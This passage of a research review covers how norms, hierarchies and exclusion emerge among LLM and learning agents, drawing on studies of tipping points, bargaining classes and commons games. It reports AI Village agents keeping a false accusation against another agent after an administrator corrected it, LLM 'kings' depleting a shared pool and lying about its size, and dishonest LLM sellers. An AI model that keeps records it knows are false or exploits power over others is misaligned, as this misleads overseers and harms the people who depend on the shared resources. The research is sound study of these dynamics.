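A simple model fits these results well. In it, each person remembers about 12 meetings and picks the name that would have worked best in them. This gives a tipping point of 24.3% for a large group. The model also explains why shorter memories lower the tipping point. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, someone who remembers 12 meetings has a 1.4% chance of having heard it in most of them. For someone who remembers five, the chance is 10%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure.

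Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on LLM agents with the letters Q and M. Every agent started with a memory full of meetings in which both sides had used the same letter. The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. The critical mass needed to overturn the norm ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to a 67% majority with Llama 2. It took more of these agents to overturn the letter that groups tended to choose from a blank start than to overturn the weaker one, which Llama 3.1 groups abandoned without any such agents. Ashery and colleagues' explanation is that agents under the stronger norm soon almost never try the other letter, because their memories give them little reason to, while agents under the weaker norm still deviate now and then.

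The range for LLM agents is so wide that almost any figure would fall within it, as the human figure does. The width is more informative than the overlap, because it reflects the models' uneven responses to the two letters, which gave each norm its own critical mass. People had no reason to prefer one made-up name for a face over another. Differences in method also affect the comparison. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings and the other agents five, and the shorter memory alone would lower Llama 3's threshold. The human experiment counted a change as successful when more than half of the ordinary members had switched, while Ashery and colleagues required 95% of recent meetings to end in a match.

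Estimates from real societies vary just as much. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* gives a usual range of 10% to 40% for the minority needed to change a norm, but mentions evidence that 0.3% was enough to change linguistic norms in English and Spanish. These estimates are hard to interpret because researchers can't repeat the same history with a smaller minority, and a norm that 0.3% of speakers seemed to overturn may have been about to change anyway.

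Even within one model, the threshold can be a range instead of a single number. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* simulated populations of 1,000 people. When less than 19% were committed to the new option, nothing changed within 50,000 steps. Above 25%, change took off in fewer than 150 steps. Between 19% and 25%, the delay depended on other traits of the population.

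### Entrenchment and instability have the same source

Ashery and colleagues describe the stronger norm's basin of attraction as larger and deeper. A population that has reached a norm is harder to dislodge from it when the basin is deeper. Depth therefore determines how hard a bad norm is to remove and how easily a good one can collapse.

The table uses the conformity formula to compare three norms that differ only in whether the agents' own bias supports them, with β = 2 throughout. The third column gives the tipping point in a large population, calculated with De Marzo and colleagues' formula. The last column shows how many rounds the norm would survive on average in a group of 50 with no fixed agents, where a round is one choice per agent.

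| Agents' bias | Support for the norm | Fixed opponents it takes to end the norm, per 100 ordinary agents | Average life in a group of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 against the norm | 94% | 4 | about 150 rounds |
| None | 98% | 19 | about 200 million rounds |
| 0.2 for the norm | 99% | 40 | over a billion billion rounds |

At least 94% of agents follow each of the three norms, so the level of agreement is a poor guide to stability. A norm that nearly everyone follows can still vanish within days. Raising conformity would not help an operator keep good norms and lose bad ones, because it makes both more stable. Only the model's bias distinguishes between them, and it may well favour the worse norm.

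How quickly a population recovers from small disturbances may be a better guide. Systems near a tipping point tend to recover slowly, just as a ball rolls back slowly in a shallow dip. *Human Values Matter* (2026) tested for this in communities of LLM agents by measuring how strongly deviations from normal carried over from one step to the next. The figure was 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another, where the agents lacked one of the values under study. At those rates, half of a disturbance would remain after about 46 steps in the first condition and 16 in the second. The study takes the slower recovery as a sign that the first community was closer to a tipping point. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also pushed both communities until they tipped.

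How stable a norm seems also depends on how long researchers observe it. Most models treat agreement as permanent once a group reaches it, as Baronchelli notes in *The emergence of consensus* (2018), yet human agreement is often fragile and changes fast. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple agents that copy whatever choice has been most common among their neighbours, in the current step and a number of past ones. A few committed agents moved around the network and never changed their choice. The researchers were looking for the critical mass of committed agents, but in many set-ups the old convention always fell if the simulation ran long enough, so they measured how long this took. Movement by the committed agents shortened the time most, and memory lengthened it. Because the committed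 agents never gave up or left, the result does not show that norms collapse without opposition.

### Memory, records and retraining

Stored memory tends to deepen entrenchment because old meetings outweigh new ones. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games in which 16 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash could each meet only three neighbours. In well-connected networks, agents that remembered two meetings matched their partners 99.6% of the time by the end, compared with 85.2% for agents that remembered ten. Longer memory also left more rival names in use. The agents mostly chose what their recent partners had chosen, so a long memory kept them using names that others had already dropped.

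Reputation records and shared protocols increase what an agent loses by being the first to abandon a norm. If the booking agents score one another for reliability, an agent that tries two-hour blocks loses points as well as machine time, and the low score carries over to later meetings. A shared message format has a similar effect, because every new program that adopts it gives the others another reason to keep it.

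Written records can outlast the agents that made them. In *TerraLingua* (2026), LLM agents lived for at most 100 steps in a simulated world but could leave texts behind. When later agents could read these texts, they built on them, and each agent produced an average of 5.3 texts, compared with 3.3 when they could not. The populations without access to earlier texts survived longer, however. The agents developed informal norms, but the study did not measure how long any norm outlived its founders, so it shows only that written records offer a way for norms to become entrenched.

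Written records can entrench something only if agents read them. The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents on different models pursue shared goals using a group chat, email and documents. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports that its agents keep exhaustive records but do not go back to them. They write guides for newcomers without telling newcomers about them, and they write down lessons that they later have to learn again. Giving them a way to search the Village's history did not solve this.

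Each Village agent also has a memory file, which it condenses when the file gets too long. This file has a different effect because it is part of the prompt at the start of every session. In one game, the agents voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any later session that starts from this note includes the accusation but not the administrator's explanation. Entrenchment therefore depends less on how much agents store than on what they see by default when they next choose.

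Retraining can move a norm from the agents' records into the model itself. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a similar loop between a model and its human users. The model and the users learn from each other's beliefs, but each treats the other's view as independent evidence even though it partly repeats their own. Suppose the model gives each user's view a weight of λ₁, and each of N − 1 users gives the model's view a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own view. A belief that passes from the model to all the users and back is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is greater than 1, as it is with 100 users and both weights just above 0.1, the group never arrives at the truth, however much new evidence its members collect.

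Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of people's messages after new versions came out. This fits the lock-in hypothesis, but new versions may also attract different users or uses, and diversity sometimes rose over time. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and knowledge that models gain independently of people as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong these forces are.

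The study is about people, but a developer who retrained booking agents on their own logs would create a comparable loop. If 94% of past bookings were for one hour, the new model might learn to favour one-hour blocks. The norm would then no longer depend on what agents remember or see others do, so wiping their memories would not remove it.

### Turnover and new models

Short memories, turnover and new models can weaken entrenchment, though turnover does so only if newcomers don't pick up the norm from other agents. A newcomer with an empty memory has no habit to break, but it will probably conform at once if it reads a shared directory.

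Switching to a new model changes the agents' conformity and bias, which can make a stable norm easy to overturn. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents drop the weaker letter on their own, so an upgrade from Llama 3 could end a norm that had seemed secure.

The change can be abrupt even if the upgrade is gradual. Suppose a large population follows norm B on a model with β = 2 and a bias of 0.2 towards B. The institute moves its agents one by one to a model with the same conformity but a bias of 0.4 towards A. The formula gives these results:

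| Stage of the upgrade | Support for B |
|---|---|
| No agents on the new model | 99% |
| 50% on the new model | 92% |
| 60% on the new model | 86% |
| 61% on the new model | 2% |
| All agents back on the old model | 6% |

An operator who watched only the first 60% of the upgrade would conclude that it was safe. The last row shows hysteresis again. Returning to the old model does not restore norm B, even though that model is biased towards it, because by then nearly all the agents see a majority for A. Anyone trying to correct a norm faces the same difficulty.

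### Clusters that keep different norms

When agents deal mainly with a few others, several norms can become entrenched in the same population instead of one.

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) gave 100 agents opposite views on the ancient puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Linked agents debated in pairs and could shift their views one step at a time along a seven-point scale. The researchers varied how often the links joined agents with opposite starting views, and ran each setup ten times.

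Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B mostly moved towards "the same ship" when many links crossed between the two sides. They moved more slowly when few links crossed, and kept a range of views when the sides were fully separate. When 90% of the agents started on one side and the groups were separate, that side kept its majority. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B barely moved in any network until the researchers also told them what their neighbours thought. After that, separation affected them too. A view that 10% of Gemma agents held at the start spread widely only when every link joined agents from opposite sides.

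Gemma's results show that a view can persist because individual agents are stubborn or because of the group they are in. Stubborn agents ignore arguments and keep their views whatever the network. If agents do respond to their neighbours, they keep their views only when they seldom meet the other side. More contact between clusters would help only in the second case.

The evidence is limited to one question, two small models and one network for each level of mixing. Llama agents drifted towards the middle even with full separation, which doesn't fit the set-up, because agents with identical views could not move each other under the rules. A few links between the groups may have remained. The agents also gained nothing by agreeing, so their shared views were opinions more than conventions.

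Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found similar clusters among agents that did gain by matching. With a memory of ten meetings, tightly clustered networks settled after 190 meetings on average and well-connected ones after 615. But the clustered networks settled sooner because each neighbourhood fixed on its own name, and more names survived overall. With a memory of two meetings, the clustered networks took longer, at 926 meetings against 419 for the well-connected ones. In all eight networks, the agents that linked different neighbourhoods matched their partners less often than the rest because their partners on each side expected different names, and long memories made this worse.

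## Unequal norms over shared resources: how hierarchy arises

In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks, some agents did worse because of their position, although no name gave any agent an advantage. A norm for allocating a scarce resource, however, can itself favour some agents, as "lower registration number first" does. If such a norm ranks a whole population and no written rule states the ranking, the population has an implicit hierarchy, which Darius and colleagues list as a risk.

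### Why sharing tends to be unequal

Both pure equilibria of the booking game (those in which neither agent chooses at random) give one agent 2 and the other 1. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014) describes the same problem for any resource that only one agent can use at a time. The pure equilibria are efficient but unfair, and the equilibrium in which both agents choose at random is fair but inefficient.

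A random signal that both agents can see, such as a coin toss, can make the outcome fairer. In the paper, all agents see a meaningless random whole number and learn what to do for each value. For each number they settle on one of the unequal outcomes by chance, so no hours are wasted and the advantages tend to cancel out. With only one number, the same agent always goes first. With ten, each of two agents goes first on five numbers on average, and the chance that either gets eight or more is 11%. If one agent gets eight, the payoffs are 1.8 and 1.2, compared with 2 and 1 when the same agent always goes first.

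Taking turns is also fair, but it requires agents to keep matching records. A ranking requires no signal or record, only that an agent recognise its partner, so it is easy to learn and keep.

### A bargaining game with three demands

Agents can split some resources, such as memory or a computing budget. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) studied a game in which two agents each demand 30, 50 or 70 units out of 100. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing. The table shows what an agent receives.

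| | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent demands 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Agent demands 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Agent demands 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The pure equilibria are 50–50, 70–30 and 30–70, and each uses up the whole resource. In the model, each agent remembers what its recent opponents demanded and makes the demand that would have earned the most against them. It occasionally picks a demand at random.

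Suppose two groups, A and B, start with equal splits, but by chance B's agents have recently met several A agents that demanded 70. If A's agents demanded 70 in a share h of those meetings and 50 in the rest, a B agent that demands 50 gets 50(1 − h) on average, while one that demands 30 always gets 30. Demanding 30 is better once h exceeds 40%. At 45%, for example, demanding 50 yields an average of only 27.5.

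As more of B's agents ask for 30, A's agents start to remember those low demands. A demand for 50 brings an A agent 50 whether its opponent asks for 30 or 50, while a demand for 70 succeeds only when the opponent asks for 30. Asking for 70 is therefore better once B's agents ask for 30 in more than five sevenths of meetings (about 71%). From then on, each group's usual demand is the best reply to the other's.

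The 40% figure holds only if the other demands are mostly for 50. If A's agents asked for 70 half the time and 30 the other half, a B agent would do best to ask for 70 and would get 35 on average.

B's agents could end the unequal norm by asking for 50 in more than about 29% of meetings (two sevenths), because A's agents would then earn more by asking for 50 too. But a B agent that does this alone gets nothing instead of 30. A smaller share of unusual demands can upset the unequal norm (29%) than the equal one (40%). Consistent with this, Axtell and colleagues derive that the population spends most of its time at the equal split in the very long run if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length, and random demands are rare.

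### How meaningless labels create classes

In a single group of agents that look alike, 50–50 is the only stable norm, because two agents have no way to tell which of them should ask for 70. Such a group can also get stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, where agents ask for either 70 or 30 and often clash. In one run, agents in this state averaged about a quarter of the resource each. An agent that has never met a demand for 50 has no reason to make one, because asking for 70 earns more than asking for 50 against an opponent that asks for 30, and both earn nothing against one that asks for 70.

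Axtell and colleagues then gave 50 agents one tag and 50 another. The tags were unrelated to ability, but agents could see them and remembered each group's demands separately. In one run, after 225 periods (averaging one meeting per agent per period), agents split equally within their own group, but one group demanded 70 from the other and got it. In another run, the lower group was also fractious, so its members did badly with one another as well as with the upper group.

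The tag is a visible feature that agents can use to decide which part to play, which they lacked in the single group. The agents are otherwise identical, and each makes the best demand it can given its experience. The model doesn't need agents to favour their own group, a separate subject of research on LLM agents, as in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026). If the names of booking agents began with a code for the building they run in, that code could serve as a tag.

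These classes last a long time. With ten agents and a memory of ten meetings, a single group took about a thousand periods to move from the fractious state to equal splits. With ten agents of each type and the same memory, escapes from a class system were so rare that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long they take. The agents getting 30 may therefore never benefit from the long-run advantage of equal splits, as Ellison argued about long-run results in general.

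### Do classes arise from nothing?

*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) changes how agents in the model learn. Each agent keeps a running average of what its own demands have earned, instead of a list of what its opponents asked for. It then makes the more profitable demands more often, without always choosing the best one. Class systems in the original model are only very long-lived. In this version they are permanent, but they formed only if one group already leaned towards high demands at the start, and never from unbiased random starts. Weisbuch concludes that bargaining can strengthen and preserve discrimination but does not create it, and notes that discrimination left by wars and invasions has often long outlasted them.

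The payoffs help explain this result. Against opponents that make all three demands equally often, asking for 30 earns an average of 30, asking for 50 earns 33 and asking for 70 earns 23, so agents without a bias lean towards the equal split at first. Axtell and colleagues started at least some of their single-group runs near the point where all three demands earn the same, which happens when opponents ask for 70 in 40% of meetings, 30 in 43% and 50 in only 17%. From there, small chance differences can move a population in any direction. Axtell and colleagues also illustrate classes with single runs and do not report how often classes formed.

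Both models support the claim that identical agents can maintain a class system. They give much weaker support to the claim that classes readily form without an initial bias, because that depends on how agents learn and where they start. Among AI agents, an instruction could create that bias without a war. If one company's agents are instructed to open negotiations with a high demand, that could be enough, and the resulting norm could outlast the instruction.

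### When small groups lose

Group size can also cause inequality. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner showed that a minority can end up with less simply because it is small, even when neither group is prejudiced and the groups do not differ intrinsically. Cailin O'Connor developed the idea further in *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017).

Suppose 10% of the agents come from company S and 90% from company L, and all meet at random. About 90% of an S agent's meetings are with L agents, but only 10% of an L agent's meetings are with S agents, so S agents learn how to deal with the other group nine times as fast. If they learn early that modest demands are safe, they settle on demanding 30, and L agents later discover that they can demand 70 from S agents. *The Cultural Red Queen and the Cultural Red King*, a chapter of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*, compares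 this to an effect between species that evolve together.

Learning faster hurts a group only if it first learns to yield. If it first learns to push, it takes the larger share before the slower group has adapted. The table shows which happens in four simple games if the slower group starts by yielding half the time and pushing the other half. In the first two games, agents can make only the two demands listed.

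| Game | Yielding earns | Pushing earns | Faster learners end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 40 or 60 out of 100 | 40 | 30 | less |
| Demand 30 or 70 out of 100 | 30 | 35 | more |
| Booking game | 0.5 | 1 | more |
| Booking game where a clash costs each agent 2 | 0.5 | 0 | less |

A minority is therefore more likely to lose out when clashes are very harmful or when yielding still brings a fairly good outcome. O'Connor finds that risk aversion strengthens the effect, which makes sense because a risk-averse agent gives more weight to the safe demand.

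In *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) looked for the effect among people. In 14 trials with 112 participants in total, minority-group members ended up with fewer resources than majority-group members. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small and the setting was artificial.

Among software agents, a group's learning speed may not depend on its size. If each company kept a shared log of its agents' meetings, the minority would no longer learn faster, because every meeting between an S agent and an L agent adds one record to each log. Two groups of equal size could also learn at different speeds, for example if one company updates its agents daily and the other monthly. The effect doesn't depend on prejudice, so removing prejudice would not prevent it. In the Nautilus article *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate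 with Power*, O'Connor argues for explicit social rules that stop inequity from mattering.

### Equal candidates with unequal wages

In the bargaining game, agents make one demand each and cannot respond to the other's. Real negotiators can refuse, make a counter-offer or go elsewhere, which might seem to protect them from bad norms. Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, show that it need not. In their model of a hiring market, all firms are alike, and all candidates are equally skilled. Each negotiation works as follows:

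1. A firm and a candidate meet, and a fair coin decides which of them proposes how to split the value of the job.
2. The other accepts or rejects the proposal.
3. After a rejection, either side can leave, which costs both of them something and sends them back to the market.
4. If both stay, the other side makes the next proposal, but the delay has reduced the value of the deal.

Candidates come in two types that differ only in their bargaining strategies. Kamp and Fish prove that a wide range of wages is stable, including unequal ones. Suppose the two types are equally common, each round of delay reduces the value by 10%, and each side loses 10% of the original value by leaving. Kamp and Fish's formula then allows one type to receive about 90% of the value while the other receives about 6%.

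A candidate accepts 6% because both sides expect that refusing would not bring a better offer, from this firm or the next. These expectations are correct as long as everyone shares them, so nobody gains by acting differently. Some candidates get less than others who are worth just as much, because everyone expects them to accept less.

Kamp and Fish also tested whether a learning algorithm could reach such an outcome in a shorter, two-player game. It did under some settings, and the starting point and the tie-breaking rule determined whether the split was unequal. These results show that discrimination is possible among equals, but not that it is likely, since equal wages are also stable. They matter for audits of hiring software because an auditor who compared only the two groups' skills, or the amount of training data about each, would find no difference that could explain the wages.

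### Ranks among learning agents

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents that learn from rewards develop a pecking order. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents. The agents met in random pairs, and each could push or yield. If both yielded, each got 0. If one pushed, it got 5 and the other got −2. If both pushed, each got −10.

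The populations consistently developed hierarchies, in which one agent of each pair nearly always pushed and the other nearly always yielded. Of the 248 different hierarchies that emerged, only 17 contained a cycle, such as agent 1 dominating agent 2, agent 2 dominating agent 3, and agent 3 dominating agent 1. The rest were strict rankings.

Chance alone seems to have determined which agents ended up on top. Six agents can form 720 strict rankings, and if 300 populations each formed one at random, we would expect about 245 different rankings, close to the number observed. But the pairs did not settle their relations independently, or only about 2% of populations would have formed a strict ranking. An agent that learned to push against some opponents probably became more likely to push against others.

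In a strict ranking, the top agent averages a payoff of 5 per meeting, the next four average 3.6, 2.2, 0.8 and −0.6, and the last gets −2. Without any norm, in the equilibrium where all agents choose at random, each would average about −0.8, so the hierarchy leaves the last agent worse off. In the booking game, by contrast, even the agent with the highest registration number does better with a ranking than without one. Whether a hierarchy benefits everyone depends on how much an agent loses by yielding.

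Taking turns or tossing a coin would have given each agent an average of 1.5, but neither was possible because each agent saw only its opponent's identity, with no shared signal or record of past meetings. The hierarchy was emergent in that no designer assigned ranks or rewarded dominance. But the designers chose a game whose pure equilibria are all unequal and gave agents only identity to coordinate on. The more often the researchers replaced the opponent's identity with a random one, the weaker dominance became.

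The ranking could also outlast the agents that formed it. Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents in a population with four untrained ones, which took over the identities of the agents they replaced. After training, a median of 80% of the relations among the four newcomers matched those of their predecessors, compared with about 50% by chance. A replacement program could likewise inherit low standing just by taking over an old account.

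### Do LLM agents form hierarchies?

These models assume agents that only respond to rewards, but LLM agents bring other habits to a negotiation. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared LLM agents with people in strategic games. The LLM agents were consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to the predictions of game theory than people were. Fairness and game theory can conflict, as in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution, in which the proposer keeps nearly everything. Models that reason better may therefore be less inclined to share equally.

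The change from equal to unequal behaviour can be sudden. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents placed different values on the same good. They acted alike when the difference was small, even though one of them could have earned more by acting differently, but both abruptly switched to pursuing their own advantage when the difference was large. A test that uses only small differences could therefore miss a hierarchy that appears at larger ones.

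Three simulation studies from 2026 examine hierarchy more directly, although in each the designers supplied part of it. In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) simulated a population of rule-based agents (without a language model) that foraged in groups of three, with one agent leading each time. Nobody assigned lasting ranks, but under the simulation's rules abler agents were more likely to lead and usually got more of the food, and offspring took after the abler parent. The hierarchy emerged from these built-in advantages.

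Mao and Tino measured how layered the pattern of who followed whom was, on a scale from 0 for a perfect hierarchy to about 1 for almost no order. When offspring differed very little from what they inherited, the score stayed above 0.9. Across 20 runs per setting, stable hierarchies formed reliably once random changes in ability were typically one or two points, compared with the first agents' average of 100. Small differences can therefore produce a lasting hierarchy if rules keep rewarding them. The simulation provides little evidence about agents of equal ability, and it did not test whether the hierarchy helped agents find food.

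*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one LLM agent power from the start. Four agents running the same model drew money from a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. The pool worked like GovSim's lake, held at most $120, and collapsed if less than $12 remained. An agent earned a third of a dollar for each dollar it took, and every agent earned 25 cents for each dollar left in the pool. In one version, all four agents were equal and each could take up to $30 a round. In another, three "peasants" chose first, and then a "king" could take any amount of what was left.

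The table shows average results from five runs per version. The third column divides the total for equal agents by four.

| Model | Total earned by four equal agents | Average per equal agent | Total earned by a king and three peasants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,052 | 263 | 953 |
| o3 | 929 | 232 | 551 |
| GPT-5 | 925 | 231 | 185 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 920 | 230 | 62 |
| o4-mini | 611 | 153 | 54 |
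| GPT-4o-mini | 1,032 | 258 | 42 |

For the last four models, the whole group earned less with a king than a single agent earned without one, so even a king that received all of the group's earnings would have earned more as an equal. Ignorance does not obviously explain this, because the models chose correctly 92% to 96% of the time when Borah asked them to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that paid more over several rounds.

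Across the eleven models that Borah tested, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds fell by 73% with a king, and by 87% if the king could also lie about the size of the pool. It fell by 35% with a "boss", which chose last but had the same $30 limit as the others. GPT-4o was an exception: all its runs with a truthful king lasted all 12 rounds. The agents could not talk to or punish one another, so the peasants could do little to restrain a king. The experiment is good evidence about how LLM agents use power, but it doesn't show how they gain it.

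*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how authority arises. Eighteen LLM agents produced goods for 30 rounds. Twelve were split between two clans, and six had no clan. In each round, the agents proposed how to divide the work, and then each agent chose its own tasks. No agent could give orders. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how far others adopted its proposals.

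Authority stayed unequal throughout. Agents that made more proposals had more authority, while talking more or having earned more made no clear difference. This is partly unsurprising, since others can't adopt proposals from an agent that makes none. Authority emerged, but the designers had built in the clans, as well as modules that told agents to judge one another's behaviour, update their relationships and let their feelings about one another guide their decisions. Without the modules, average authority fell by 39% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and by 70% on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports identical figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on several measures, which suggests a copying error, so the 70% may come from only one of them.

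Ji and colleagues also report that clan membership helped well-regarded agents gain authority when all agents had the same skills. The evidence is weak. The effect disappeared when skills differed, and in comparisons between models it was not statistically clear for any of the three, though GPT-4o-mini's result was borderline.

### When an unequal norm is unfair

Equal splits settle disputes without a fight, just as rankings do, so this common efficiency argument does not by itself favour rankings. In the bargaining game, the equal norm and the class system both use the whole resource. Axtell and colleagues add that claimants can share something indivisible, such as a bus seat, by having equal chances of getting it. Efficiency favours a ranking only if equal sharing causes losses, for example because agents keep losing track of turns, or if some agents gain much more from the resource than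 others. If an hour's delay costs one team 100 and another team 1, letting the first team go first saves 99 each time. This would justify ranking jobs by the cost of delay, but not by registration number.

Prior claims can also justify inequality. The bargaining game assumes that both agents start with equal claims, but if one team paid for 70% of a machine, a 70–30 split of its hours may be fair. A rule that serves earlier requests first is harder to judge. It is reasonable if everyone had the same chance to ask, but less so if one company's agents always get in first because they have a faster connection.

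Payoff tables also leave out need. Suppose one team runs a flood forecast that must be ready by six each morning, while another team may be able to wait until noon. Strict turn-taking would make the first team miss half its deadlines, so an equal norm would be worse than an unequal one. Agents that only count each team's hours would miss this, though agents that developers have trained to consider the worst-off might recognise it.

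None of these defences applies to the tags in Axtell and colleagues' model or the ranks in Rachum and colleagues' populations. The agents had the same abilities, claims and needs, so the inequality was arbitrary. It was also unfair only if it wronged someone. A booking agent doesn't book the machine for its own use, and none of these experiments tested whether agents have interests of their own. If they have none, inequality among them matters only through its effects on people.

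Those effects depend on how ranks are distributed among owners. Suppose ten teams have ten booking agents each, and lower registration numbers go first. If the institute assigned the numbers at random, each team's agents would average close to 1.5 per meeting, usually within about 0.1, because good and bad ranks would nearly cancel out. If it numbered the agents in the order their teams joined, the first team's agents would average 1.95 and the last team's 1.05. Inequality among the agents is the same in both cases, but some people wait much longer than others only in the second case.

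*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) argues that hierarchies among agents will reinforce inequality among their users. The argument is based on research about human groups, not on experiments with agents, and the example suggests that it holds mainly when an agent's rank depends on who owns it. That could easily happen if some people can afford better agents.

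Differences in bargaining style could have the same effect. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), LLM agents bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while agents that used statistical reasoning to maximise their gains often refused. If the two kinds bargained with each other, the people represented by the LLM agents would probably get less. An operator who checked only the total gains might not notice, because the study found that very different behaviour can produce similar totals.

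## Exclusion of agents that do not conform

Exclusion is the loss of partners, resources or influence because an agent does not follow the prevailing norm. It depends on the agent's behavior, so a newcomer that the booking agents ignore because of its message format can end the exclusion by changing the format. If they ignored it because of the company that owns it, that would be discrimination, and changing the format would not help.

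### Four causes

The table shows four ways in which a newcomer can lose out, and whether another agent has to intend it.

| Cause | Example | Does it need intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed coordination | The others cannot read the newcomer's requests | No |
| Punishment | The others refuse to swap slots with it because it broke a rule | Yes |
| Avoidance | The others prefer partners that have caused them fewer clashes | They choose to avoid it, but need not want it to lose |
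| Bad reputation | Agents that have never met it turn it down because of what others say about it | The strangers may only be cautious, though whoever spread the story may intend harm |

Punishment and avoidance can look the same from outside. If dealing with the newcomer becomes profitable again, an agent that was only avoiding it will resume dealing with it, while a punisher will keep refusing until the newcomer has been penalized enough for its breach.

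Punishment can sustain almost any rule, so it can exclude agents that break useless rules as well as agents that do harm. But LLM agents don't always punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group whose members could pay to punish one another and a group without punishment. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), reasoning models chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers because LLM customers did not enforce honesty. Some harmful agents may therefore not be excluded.

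### What a dissenter loses

In the naming game, an agent scores 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch. If 23 of 24 agents use one name and the other agent uses a different one, the dissenter scores −50 at every meeting. It would score 100 by conforming, so dissent leaves it 150 points worse off per meeting.

If k agents use the dissenting name, each meets k − 1 others that use it and 24 − k that do not. Each therefore averages [100(k − 1) − 50(24 − k)]/23 points per meeting.

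| Dissenters | Average for each | Average if one of them switched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | 100 |
| 2 | −43 | 93 |
| 8 | −4 | 54 |
| 9 | 2 | 48 |
| 12 | 22 | 28 |
| 13 | 28 | 22 |

Dissenters avoid a loss only when there are at least nine of them, and each of the nine would still score far higher by switching. Holding out scores better than switching only when the dissenters are the majority. By Kittock's 90% test, a norm has emerged once 22 of the 24 agents follow it, which leaves two agents losing 43 points per meeting. Some studies use much lower thresholds. *In Search of Machine Normativity* gives a range of 35% to 100%, so the agents outside a "norm" may outnumber those that follow it.

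A lone dissenter loses points and also lowers every other agent's score by about 6.5 points per meeting on average. Dissenters lose points because they meet partners at random. Two dissenters that dealt only with each other would get 100 points every time, but each would have only one partner.

### Private conventions

A dissenter in the naming game can switch, but agents that developed their habits elsewhere may not know what to switch to. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and give each other hints. Agents that had trained together by reinforcement learning averaged 23.97 out of 25, but when the researchers paired agents from separate training runs of the same method, the average fell to 2.52. For example, one agent hinted at a particular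 colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this to mean "play your second card".

The proposed remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the colours for each agent during training. A code that relies on a particular colour then fails, so agents learn strategies that a stranger can also work out. In a simpler game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the other pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of those nine at random match only one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points. Other-play leads both to the 0.9 lever because it is the only one with a different payoff from the rest.

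Other-play raised the Hanabi score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict which cards were playable raised it to 17.65 on its own, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club scored 15.75 on average with an other-play agent, compared with 9.15 with a conventionally trained one.

Other-play requires designers to know which labels are arbitrary. Even then, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), it can produce several equally good strategies that don't work together. Adding a rule for choosing among them solves this only if every designer adopts the same arbitrary rule, and the research was trying to avoid that kind of prior agreement. The other main approach, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), is to train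 agents with partners that are as diverse as possible.

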